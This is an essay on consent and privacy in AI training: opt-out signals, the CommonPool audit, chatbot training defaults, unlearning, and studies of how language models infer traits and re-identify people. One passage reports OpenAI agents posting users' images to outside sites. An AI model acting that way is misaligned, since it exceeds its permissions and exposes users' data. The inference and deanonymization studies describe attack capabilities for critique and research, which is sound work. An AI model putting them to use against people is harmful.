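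On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which lets a site operator refuse AI training by all participating companies with a couple of lines in robots.txt. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced their support at about the same time, and all four have committed to support it by 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises to implement it "in the coming months". The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that adoption by companies this large could make it the standard in practice.

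This would remove the need to name every crawler, but it would not obviously fix the problem Lee and colleagues found in CommonPool, where the images reach developers through intermediaries. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, objects that the four companies have not promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying material from other scrapers. Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR also objects that the proposal treats training as permitted unless the site refuses.

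Abu-Fadel also cites a measurement that, over 30 days, the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to some 50 publishers' sites, and only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt. This share is less damning than it looks, because a crawler needs to read the file only once to learn the rules for thousands of pages, and 0.15% of a billion is still 1.5 million readings, or around a thousand per site per day. The figure doesn't show whether the crawlers then obeyed the rules.

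Whether anyone can force scrapers to obey these signals depends on the country. Lee and colleagues say robots.txt is legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research, and cite a 2024 decision by a Hamburg court. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes it as unenforceable. Cooper adds that most of the largest American and European developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respecting machine-readable preferences. The new signal therefore has somewhat more force in Europe than "voluntary" suggests.

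### Whose refusal it is

Even if every crawler obeyed every signal, the employee in the Christmas photograph would be no better off unless the blogging company happened to want what she wanted. Lee and colleagues define "data consent" as permission obtained through the procedure set by the data's owner or host. Because real ownership is hard to trace online, they count whoever put the image on a web page as its owner. That definition is sensible for studying copyright, but it leaves out the person in the picture.

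The IETF draft has the same gap. Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt implies only that the preference came from the server. They also expect that a contract explicitly permitting a use will override the preference in most cases. A forum could therefore use robots.txt to refuse training by anyone, then sell its users' posts to one AI company. The refusal would have protected the forum's bargaining position, and the people described in the posts would have had no part in either decision.

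*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* shows whose data is in CommonPool, a web-scraped dataset. In April 2025 its researchers tried to download a random thousandth of the dataset, a subset of 12.8 million samples. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. For almost one in five of these broken links, the site denied access to the researchers' download script, although CommonPool's curators had been able to copy the image two years earlier.

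The researchers used software to flag possible personal information, then checked the results by hand because the software raised many false alarms. They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. To find résumés, they searched the text in the images for words such as "curriculum vitae", which produced 3,634 downloadable candidates. Of these, 805 were legible and did not look fake. They then looked for each person online and counted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. They confirmed 168, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full dataset. The true number is probably higher, since real people with no public profile would not have been counted.

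Most of the 168 résumés gave contact details, and some disclosed the applicant's religion, disability or criminal record. The applicants had probably chosen to share those facts with employers. But some résumés also gave details about people who were not applicants, such as referees' phone numbers, a father's name or children's dates of birth. In another case, the caption on a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed gave the child's full name and medical condition.

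CommonPool's links often didn't lead to the site where someone had first posted a document. Three image-hosting domains, belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, supplied 134 of the 168 résumés. The researchers traced one military document with a social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, but CommonPool's copy came from a different image host. Deleting the original post would not have removed that copy, and neither would a robots.txt ban on the original site, because a ban covers only the site that sets it.

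The curators' main safeguard for people was face blurring. To test it, the researchers ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' tool had found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed real human faces, and the rest were drawings or mistakes. Scaled up to the full dataset, the tool found no faces in an estimated 100 to 119 million images that contain them.

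The curators' face-blurring tool worked fairly well as software. It detected faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, some of them wrongly, so it probably missed only 3% or 4% of the pictures with faces. Most of the missed faces were small, and a stranger might struggle to recognise them. But the full dataset is so large that this error rate still leaves a hundred million images with missed faces. Users can also switch the blurring off, and the table gives the position of every detected face, which would help anyone who wanted to collect faces.

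Blurring faces also leaves other personal information in the image files. About 102,000 images in the subset had location data attached. In a sample of 5,000 of those, 28.6% contained exact coordinates, which suggests roughly 29 million such images across CommonPool. About 6% of the images with coordinates also had someone's full name in the metadata. Models trained on the blurred images could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance.

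People who discover their own data in a web-scraped dataset have little recourse. After one person found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked to have them removed, a member of the LAION team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. This was correct in a narrow sense, since LAION published only links. But the website's operator could equally have replied that it had never agreed to the images being included in the dataset.

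### Does publishing something amount to consent?

The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that scraping personal data conflicts with almost every principle of privacy law. As *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* summarises their case, scrapers collect data without notice, consent or a specified purpose, keep it whether or not they need it, and put it to uses nobody had in mind when it was posted. People can't ask a scraper to correct or delete their data if they don't know the scraper exists. Solove and Hartzog's leading example is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from social media photographs and drew large fines from regulators.

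Both scholars also reject the idea that information loses all protection once it is public. Scattered facts have what privacy scholars call practical obscurity, meaning that anyone could find them but hardly anyone will make the effort. The party photograph is harmless on a blog with forty readers, but less so when someone can search for every picture of the employee at once, even though no single picture has become more public.

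The opposing case is that someone who posts a picture publicly, when they could have restricted it to friends, accepts that strangers will look at it, copy it and learn from it. Search engines, archives, journalists and social scientists all depend on that understanding. Nobody could ask everyone who appears on the web for permission, so a rule requiring it would end large-scale scraping, including the useful kinds. The rule might also favour the biggest platforms, which already hold their own users' data.

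American privacy law exempts some public information. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig explain that the federal rule on financial privacy leaves most publicly available information unregulated, and that California's privacy law also has an exemption for such information. But the federal laws on health and education records still protect information that has become public elsewhere, at least when it is held by the hospitals and schools they cover. Europe's data protection law has no general exemption for public data, though it may allow scraping without consent on the ground of legitimate interests.

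The argument that people consent to reuse by publishing is strongest for those who recently posted about themselves, knowing what AI companies do. It fails for the children and referees in the résumés, because they published nothing. It is also weak for older material. Most of the résumé images that the researchers could date had been online since before 2022, when few people had heard of generative AI. Their owners could have foreseen that search engines would index them and neighbours might look at them, but could hardly have foreseen AI training. Even today, someone who knows about scraping may post publicly because they have no other way to reach an audience, and most of the Twitter users whom Fiesler and Proferes surveyed did not regard a public tweet as permission.

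A better version of the argument is that nobody needs consent to learn from what is in plain view. Solove and Hartzog's objections are harder to apply here, because several of them would also rule out search engines. A search engine also copies personal data without asking, for whatever its users may want to look up. One difference is that it sends people back to the source, and a deleted page eventually disappears from the results. The IETF draft's definition of search requires a link to the original location. A training set has no such connection, and CommonPool's curators discarded the page address that would have provided one.

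The strength of the obscurity argument also depends on how scraped data is used. The argument is very strong against Clearview, whose product exists to identify people, but weaker against a language model that adjusts its parameters slightly after processing one blog post among billions and never reproduces the post. How much weaker depends on what the finished model can reveal or infer about the people in its training data, which the two audits did not test because they examined only the data.

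Asking everyone for permission does seem impossible. The researchers needed several rounds of checking by hand to match 168 résumés to real people, even though the résumés had names at the top. A developer would have to identify everyone in CommonPool before asking their permission, and identifying them would invade their privacy more than the scraping did.

But being unable to ask people for permission does not mean developers have it. In research, a review board decides whether the difficulty of asking justifies a waiver, but web scraping normally has no such board. The difficulty also arises partly because developers choose to collect billions of items before looking at them. They can't ask everyone, but they could recheck robots.txt before each download, keep the page addresses, and leave out sites that are full of other people's résumés. These steps still would not tell the employee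 that her photograph was in the dataset.

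## What do people agree to when their posts and conversations are used for training?

A company that runs a chatbot or a social network can ask its users for permission at any time, so the practical excuse for scraping, that nobody could find and ask everyone on the web, doesn't apply to user data. Most companies still don't ask, and train on what people type unless the user changes a setting that is explained in documents few users open.

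### Who trains on conversations by default

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts by default, including those on the paid Plus and Pro plans. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, users can refuse by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data controls. If the warehouse employee has a personal account and has never found that setting, OpenAI may train on her sick-leave email.

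Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on people's chats with its chatbot, Claude, only if they turned training on. Anthropic then gave existing users until 8 October to accept new terms and choose whether to allow training (*Updates to our consumer terms*, 2025). After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic says it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the same policy as an opt-out because it permits training unless the user disables the setting.

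King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Google, Meta and Microsoft also trained on consumer chats by default in May 2025. This seems to have become the industry norm. In March 2026, Christakis (2026) found in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that every major provider did it, and in September, James (2026) reported in *How To Stop AI Companies From Training On Your Data* that Grok did too.

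Social networks claim similar rights over posts. Meta can already train on the public posts of ordinary Facebook and Instagram users, according to the Associated Press's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). The A.V. Club's *Twitter enshittifies away right to stop AI from scraping your stuff* quotes terms that let X train AI models on users' posts, "whether generative or another type". That phrase would cover a model that only scores people, which the IETF's draft definition of training excludes.

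Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its developer platform unless the organisation opts in. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system in which paying customers get privacy by default, although Plus subscribers pay and don't get it. The default depends on whether the customer is an organisation, which is more likely to have a lawyer read the contract. If the employee had used an account that her employer bought, OpenAI would not have trained on her request by default, but she would have typed it into a workspace that her employer manages.

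Opting out does not cover all of a user's conversations. OpenAI applies the choice only to new ones. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may still process some content from people who have opted out, and Christakis found at least two providers where one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. Someone who clicks thumbs-down because the chatbot misunderstood her symptoms probably means to complain, not to allow training on the conversation.

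The training switch also doesn't control other uses of a conversation. For example, Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* describes a policy change that lets Facebook use people's exchanges with its AI to choose what they see.

Finally, the account holder controls the training setting, but the data may be about someone else. If a colleague asks a chatbot how to complain about covering the employee's Mondays, only the colleague's setting determines whether that conversation can be used for training. Anthropic has a separate "Non-User Privacy Policy", but the people it concerns have little reason to visit Anthropic's website.

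### What the privacy policies disclose

King and colleagues at Stanford University examined how much users could learn from the documents of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents that appeared during sign-up or in the settings. They classified the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second researcher reviewed each person's work.

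All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, the evidence was a notice in the interface of its Nova chatbot, because its privacy policies didn't mention AI training. When a company said that it "may" train on something, King and colleagues assumed that it did unless another passage ruled it out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it may overstate what some companies do.

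Several companies also trained on data from their other products. Microsoft listed data from its Bing search engine, its MSN site and people's interactions with advertisements. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. Only Microsoft said it removed specific kinds of personal data, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, from chats before training. King and colleagues point out that the rest of a conversation can still be revealing, and that a model may infer what the company has removed.

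The companies kept chats for widely different lengths of time. Google kept them for 18 months by default, but if human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, detached from the user's account. Under its new terms, Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user refused training and for five years if the user allowed it. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI could keep at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the six companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats, though Google did so only if the teenager opted in, and it did not ask a parent for permission.

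Users would have had trouble finding all this out. To understand ChatGPT's practices, the researchers needed OpenAI's main privacy policy, an addendum on data processing and four pages of frequently asked questions. Most companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to the secondary documents.

The paper's text says that Google gave no clear way to opt out, but its summary table says that Google offered one. The text and table also conflict on whether Google trained on uploaded images. These inconsistencies may be simple slips, but they suggest that one user would find it hard to get the answers right, since five researchers struggled to.

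### What users think opting out does

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. The recruitment notice did not mention privacy, so it should not have attracted people unusually worried about it. Participants saw a mock settings screen and chose what they thought was the most likely effect of opting out of training.

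Just over half (54%) chose the correct answer, that the company would stop training on their data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would carry on as before. Almost half expected that deleting their chats or account would remove their data from the model immediately or within a few days. Someone who believes this might reasonably type whatever she likes now and plan to opt out if she regrets it, but the model may already have learned from her data by then.

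Only 15 of the 211 participants in Malki and colleagues' survey (7.1%) had opted out of training, and only 61 knew they could. Malki and colleagues say that about three-quarters of those 61 had left training on, which is consistent with 15 opting out, but the count printed beside that figure is 41, or about two-thirds. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a larger survey of 3,270 UK adults, also reports that most people don't know they can opt out. It found that most don't know about the training either, whereas 76% of Malki and colleagues' participants said they had heard of it. That difference may be because Malki and colleagues' participants were well educated and had been told in the survey what training was.

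When asked about a company that uses chats to improve its models, 74% of participants were slightly concerned or not concerned at all, and only 9% chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale of concern. That share rose to 59% for a company that analyses someone's budgeting questions to predict their financial behaviour and sells the predictions to credit agencies, though only 20% of participants had previously heard of anything like this.

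The second scenario includes a sale and a damaged credit score, which people may have objected to more than the inference. Even so, a switch for "improving the model" concerns the use that worried people least. People can be calm about training and still consider their chats sensitive. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive.

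### A chatbot policy beside a research consent form

OpenAI explains training to users in its help pages, which it does not present as a consent form. The main page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, dates from March 2026, and other pages describe the controls. The table compares these explanations with five things that a research consent form should cover under the Common Rule.

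| Element | Research consent form | OpenAI's explanations to ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the study is for and how long participation will last | Making models more accurate, capable and safe, and better at solving the user's problems |
| Foreseeable risks | Reasonably foreseeable risks or discomforts | Steps to reduce personal information in training data; the reasons given for training are all benefits |
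| Alternatives | Other procedures or treatments that might be better for the subject | Using ChatGPT with training switched off, or using a temporary chat |
| Withdrawal | Leaving at any time without penalty | No training on new conversations after opting out; account deletion |
| Contact | Whom to ask about the research, the subject's rights or an injury | A privacy centre and a procedure for privacy requests |

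OpenAI does well on alternatives, because the employee can refuse training and still get her email written. Refusing used to be harder. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) describes how people who used ChatGPT's opt-out switch in 2023 also lost their chat history. They could opt out and keep their history by submitting a separate form, but the link was in a help article, and some of the study's participants stayed in the training pool because they wanted their history. OpenAI now also offers temporary chats, which it doesn't use for training while they remain temporary. This is close to the control over individual conversations that several participants had expected.

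The purpose people agree to is much vaguer than in most research consent forms. Unlike a study, a company's work to make its models more accurate has no end point. Broad consent in research is similarly open-ended, but it comes with a warning about future studies.

The row on risks is the weakest. King and colleagues likewise criticize OpenAI and Microsoft for justifying training by describing its benefits for everyone without stating the risks to users.

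None of the explanations in the table mentions attribute inference or group harm. Reducing the personal information in training data helps limit memorisation but does little to stop a model from learning the patterns that make inference possible. OpenAI acknowledges that the web pages it trains on may contain personal information, but acknowledging this is different from warning the employee that other people's data could reveal something about her. King and colleagues report no such warning from any of the six companies, though they were not specifically looking for one.

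Few research forms would do better on group harm, which the Common Rule doesn't require review boards to consider.

### Meta's commercial terms

In October 2026, Meta tried to extend its permission from what businesses post on its platforms to what they publish on their own websites. Its new commercial terms would have let it crawl any site associated with a business account. Meta could have used the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products, according to the terms quoted in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026). The terms would have applied to every business customer, without payment. Meta said it wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites.

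*Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that Meta deleted the word "train" from the terms and limited the permission to "advertising and business products" on 16 October, the day after Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, reported on them. On 23 October, Meta postponed the start date from 30 October to 20 November. Courts in Norway and Brazil then provisionally blocked the terms, and the UK's competition regulator opened an investigation. By 5 November, Meta had paused the terms indefinitely.

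Deleting "train" may have made little difference, since training a model is one way to improve an advertising product. The pause also leaves Meta's older advertising terms in place, and Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that they already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training.

Publishers got the wording changed within a day because they had lawyers, trade associations and newspapers. Meta can already use the public posts of ordinary users, who have no comparable bargaining power, although those in the UK and EU can object to some uses. The publishers were also mainly defending their own content. If a local newspaper had accepted the terms to keep its business account, it would in effect have agreed on behalf of everyone named in its court reports.

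### The images OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, company discloses new security incidents* that OpenAI had found 53 cases in which an agent posted a ChatGPT user's image to an image-hosting site. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had taken down most but not all of the images.

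The images came from users who had not opted out of training, so OpenAI was allowed to train on them, but this doesn't show that it did. The training setting may still have affected whose images the agents could reach, and users who left it on had no reason to expect agents to reach their images.

This was a leak, not a harm from analyzing data in aggregate. OpenAI could count the images, trace the links and ask someone to delete them. A general warning that data may leak, which many research forms include, would have covered the risk. But nobody could have expected a form to describe how this leak happened, since, according to Mills, it was the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

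In research on human subjects, a review board can act on risks that the consent form didn't cover. The Common Rule requires institutions to have procedures for promptly telling the board about unanticipated problems that put subjects at risk, and the board can then suspend the study. An AI company normally has no such board.

### Withdrawing data from a trained model

Deleting the employee's conversation does not undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it, because of how training works.

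Software adjusts the model's numbers, or parameters, in a long series of small steps, each based on one batch of text. In the simplest form of the procedure, the rule is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the parameters at step t, Bₜ is the batch of text, and L is the prediction error. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the software moves the parameters a short distance, set by η, in the opposite direction.

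Suppose the employee's conversation is in batch 500. Leaving it out would slightly change the parameters after that step. Each later gradient depends on the current parameters, so every later update would change too. The finished model therefore has no separate contribution from her that someone could subtract. To get exactly the model that would have existed without her conversation, the developer would have to rerun the training from step 500. Malki and colleagues note that retraining a large model for every deletion request is computationally infeasible.

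Machine unlearning aims to remove data's influence from a model with less computation than retraining it from scratch. One approach divides the training data into parts and trains a separate component on each, so that a deletion affects only one component. King and colleagues mention language models from the Allen Institute for AI that let data owners decide when their data is active. That could suit a publisher or hospital that contributes a large collection, but it is harder to see how it would work for one person whose chats are mixed with those of millions of others.

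Developers can usually only approximate the removal of an unwanted passage from a model that already exists. They train the model a little further to make the passage less likely to appear, while also training it on other text so that it doesn't get worse at everything else. This can stop the model from reproducing the passage, but it is harder to show that the information is gone, because a differently worded prompt might still bring it out.

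In 2025, Malki and colleagues reviewed this research and found that it was questionable whether unlearning worked on large language models, and that companies had not widely adopted it. Many methods also assume that private data is neatly structured and easy to find. That assumption holds for a phone number but not for details about the employee's Mondays, which are revealing only in combination with other facts.

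According to King and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete the personal data they had used to train AI systems and the resulting algorithms. None of the three was a major developer of language models.

Even perfect unlearning would only produce the model that would have existed without the employee's conversation, so it would not protect her from inferences based on what other people disclosed.

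### The case for training by default

Companies have a reasonable case for training on chats. OpenAI says that exposure to real problems makes its models more accurate, capable and safe. Microsoft says that more diverse conversations help Copilot serve different languages and regions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts part of this case in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), which says that AI tools generally become more accurate and useful as they train on more information.

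Training on user data benefits users, including those who opt out. If everyone opted out, expecting others to contribute, the models would improve more slowly for everyone. Medical research has the same problem, but researchers usually still ask for permission.

A company could also argue that an opt-in would produce too little data, and the evidence for this is indirect but plausible. Most people leave settings alone, so if only 7% switch training off, perhaps not many more would switch it on. Those who did would probably be unusually keen on technology, so their conversations would be a poor sample of what everyone else needs. Anthropic tried an opt-in and gave it up, which suggests that it produced less data than the company wanted.

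Three-quarters of Malki and colleagues' participants had little or no concern about training, which is the companies' best evidence about users' wishes. Many people who leave the setting on may well not mind. But 71% of the same participants hadn't known that they could opt out, so a company can't tell which users are content and which are unaware of the choice. This makes it a much weaker defence to say that anyone can change the setting.

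King and colleagues want developers to be required to ask people to opt in. They also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone", which they say is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. Alternatively, developers could set no default and make everyone choose before continuing, with both answers equally easy to give. Anthropic's 2025 notice partly did this by making existing users decide. This approach would probably produce more data than an opt-in that people have to find for themselves, and the company would have a record of what each person chose. But that choice would still cover only training, not what anyone may later use the model to infer.

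## What can AI models infer from ordinary text and images?

A consent form that warned people about inference would have to cover what a model can infer about them, how little data it needs, and how often it is wrong. Researchers have measured these using Facebook likes, forum posts, chatbot histories, photographs and accounts under false names. Models are usually right about someone's sex or relationship status and much less reliable about income or education.

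### From Facebook likes to Reddit posts

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested how much people's Facebook "Likes" reveal about them. A Like is a click that endorses something, such as a band or a brand. The researchers had the Likes, profiles and some test results of 58,466 American volunteers. They reduced each person's Likes to at most 100 summary scores and fitted a simple statistical formula to predict traits from them.

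Given one gay man and one straight man, the formula correctly told them apart 88% of the time. The figure was 95% for one Black and one white American, and 85% for one Democrat and one Republican. Telling two men apart in this way is much easier than being right about 88% of all men. An 88% score is compatible with a cut-off that catches about 80% of gay men and wrongly flags about 20% of straight men. In the study, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. Among 1,000 such men, that cut-off would correctly flag about 34 and wrongly flag about 191, so roughly six out of seven flagged men would be straight.

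Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the formula relied mostly on popular things that gay users liked somewhat more often than other people did, such as Britney Spears. Kosinski and colleagues counted a man as gay if his profile said he was interested only in men, so a gay man who hid this on Facebook counted as straight. If the formula correctly predicted that he was gay, the study recorded an error, although he may have had the most to lose from that prediction.

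The volunteers had agreed to take part, according to the University of Cambridge. But anyone with such a formula can apply it to people who never volunteered, and Likes were public by default at the time.

The 2013 method needed data from thousands of people who had already disclosed the attributes being predicted. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, instead gave the comments of 520 Reddit users to nine ordinary language models that had not been trained for the task. The models had to guess eight attributes, including age, income and location. The researchers spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and inferring the attributes themselves, then scored the models against their own answers. GPT-4, the most accurate model, matched the researchers' answers 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within three guesses. Staab and colleagues estimate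 that models make these inferences at a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times as fast. GPT-4 saw only the comments, while the researchers could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web.

GPT-4's 85.5% score covers only the answers the researchers were fairly sure of, which were 1,066 of a possible 4,160. Even in Reddit forums chosen because people were likely to reveal personal details there, a patient reader could find only about a quarter of the details sought, and GPT-4 found most of those. The researchers deduced the answers themselves rather than asking the users, so when GPT-4 made the same mistake as the researchers, it counted as a success.

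### How three remarks give someone away

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that builds on one from Staab and colleagues. Someone writes about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn", complains that a shop now charges more "for 34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after coming home from school. A language model infers that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne.

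The woman never states her city, sex or age. Melbourne is known for the hook turn, in which drivers turning right first pull over to the left, keeping cars off the tram tracks. The size 34D is for bras, which suggests that the buyer is a woman. *Twin Peaks* reached Australian television in 1991, and someone who was 13 to 18 that year was 45 to 50 in 2023, when Staab and colleagues published their paper. The woman supplies only these clues, and the model interprets them using general knowledge about driving, underwear and television that it learned from other people's writing.

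Each clue could mislead. A man could be buying a present, a teacher also comes home from school, and people watch old series decades later. More posts make mistakes less likely because clues to the same fact reinforce one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a forum user lives in Melbourne are 1 to 500, and that people there are 1,000 times as likely as others to complain about hook turns. After that complaint, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of Melbourne. If the same person later complains about a late tram, and people in Melbourne are ten times as likely to do that, the odds rise to 20 to 1. Multiplying the numbers is correct only if the clues are independent.

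Combining clues to different facts narrows down who the person could be. Melbourne has a little over five million people, of whom very roughly 200,000 are women aged 45 to 50. That group is still large, but knowing the person's job and suburb would quickly shrink it.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much additional posts help language models link profiles belonging to the same person. They split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and had the models match them. When the two profiles had only one film in common, the models matched 3.1% of users, at a setting where 90% of their matches were correct. With ten or more films in common, they matched 48.1%.

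### Chatbot histories

The best evidence on real chatbot conversations comes from Zaman and Garimella (2026), *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They paid 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories. They removed messages in which people stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

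Their results for each group imply that the model correctly identified country for about 81% of people, gender for 76% and age bracket for 52%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 43%, 66% and 40%. The model therefore did much better than this baseline on country, but surprisingly little better on gender. The country result may overstate the model's ability, because Brazilians could be identified by their use of Portuguese, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names from the messages. If they didn't, a mention of Lagos would have made the person's country easy to guess.

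The errors were systematic. The model correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In its written explanations, it often treated technical questions as a sign that a person was male, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and modern interests as a sign that they were young. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, so a current frontier model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

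Health is harder to test on real people, because researchers would need both their private conversations and their medical details. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) used 240 synthetic conversations instead. One AI model played a person with a profile taken from an American health survey, and another played a supportive chatbot. The simulated people were instructed to treat personal information as private. A model then read each transcript and tried to fill in 21 attributes of the person's profile. It guessed about nine of them, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it recovered about a third of each profile. Some of the correct answers required no inference, because the simulated people occasionally stated their age or marital status outright.

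The two studies that cover the widest range of attributes found the same order from easiest to hardest to infer. The table shows how often the model's first guess was right.

| Attribute | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, Reddit comments | Wang and colleagues: GPT-5.4, synthetic chats |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 100% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Age | 78.3% | 86.7% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 64.8% |
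| Education | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| Income | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The income figures rest on only 40 Reddit users and eight chats.

Wang and colleagues also ran their model on transcripts of real counselling sessions and found that the synthetic conversations focused on depression and left out much of ordinary life. The model never guessed whether a simulated person was pregnant, but it did guess in 28% of the real sessions. Nobody could check those guesses, because the transcripts came without profiles. The real sessions are probably better evidence of what a model could infer about the warehouse employee who asked about cheese and nausea.

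*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) says its researchers knew of only one earlier dataset that used real people's text, the one by Staab and colleagues. They overlooked some work, but the paper is right that real data are scarce, largely because publishing them would expose the people concerned.

Researchers can also check an inference by asking the person it describes. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), users rated 48.8% of a system's inferences from their phone data as completely accurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. The paper compares this with an earlier finding that major data brokers, companies that sell personal profiles, were right about age and gender 24.4% of the time. The comparison is loose because people are more likely to agree with a general statement about themselves than a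 broker is to guess their age bracket correctly.

### Photographs

Photographs often contain coordinates in their metadata, as the audits of CommonPool found, but a model may be able to infer a photograph's location from the image alone. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed about 26% of its test images within one kilometre of the correct location and 58% within 25 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did somewhat worse. Half of its guesses were within 29 kilometres, but its average error was 1,321 kilometres because some guesses were on the wrong side of the world.

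Accuracy also depends heavily on the pictures. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the same model's accuracy varied widely between image collections. A famous square is easier to locate than a kitchen, but *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on 50 private selfies in which OpenAI's o3 model located people much better than non-experts could.

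### Accounts under false names

Re-identification means linking an anonymous record or account to a particular person, which goes further than inferring that the writer is probably a woman in Melbourne. Language models have made re-identification much cheaper.

Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. It correctly named 226 of them, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. In a larger test, their system searched for the Hacker News accounts of 987 people among about 89,000 candidates. It found 45.1% of the accounts at a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, while an older statistical method found 0.1%.

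Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise their identity are easier to find than people who hide it. They did not test accounts on these sites whose owners were trying to stay anonymous, because identifying those owners would have harmed them.

The figure is much lower for a less favourable sample. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with people about how they used AI at work, with identifying details removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to re-identify all the interviewees but could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since there was no list of real identities to check against. Lermen and colleagues had earlier identified nine people in the same collection by focusing on 33 scientists who discussed their past research, which is easier to trace because published papers name their authors.

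People in old anonymized datasets have also become easier to identify. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two of a person's film ratings, slightly altered, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the established method, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, so not every leading model beat the established method. Scientific prose can also reveal who wrote it. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), language models picked the right author of an anonymous text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

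### What a model remembers and what it works out

A model can memorize facts about a person only if its training data included text about them. Its ability to infer personal facts comes from the training data as a whole and extends to people who do not appear in it. Opting out can therefore reduce what a model memorizes about someone without much reducing what it can infer about them.

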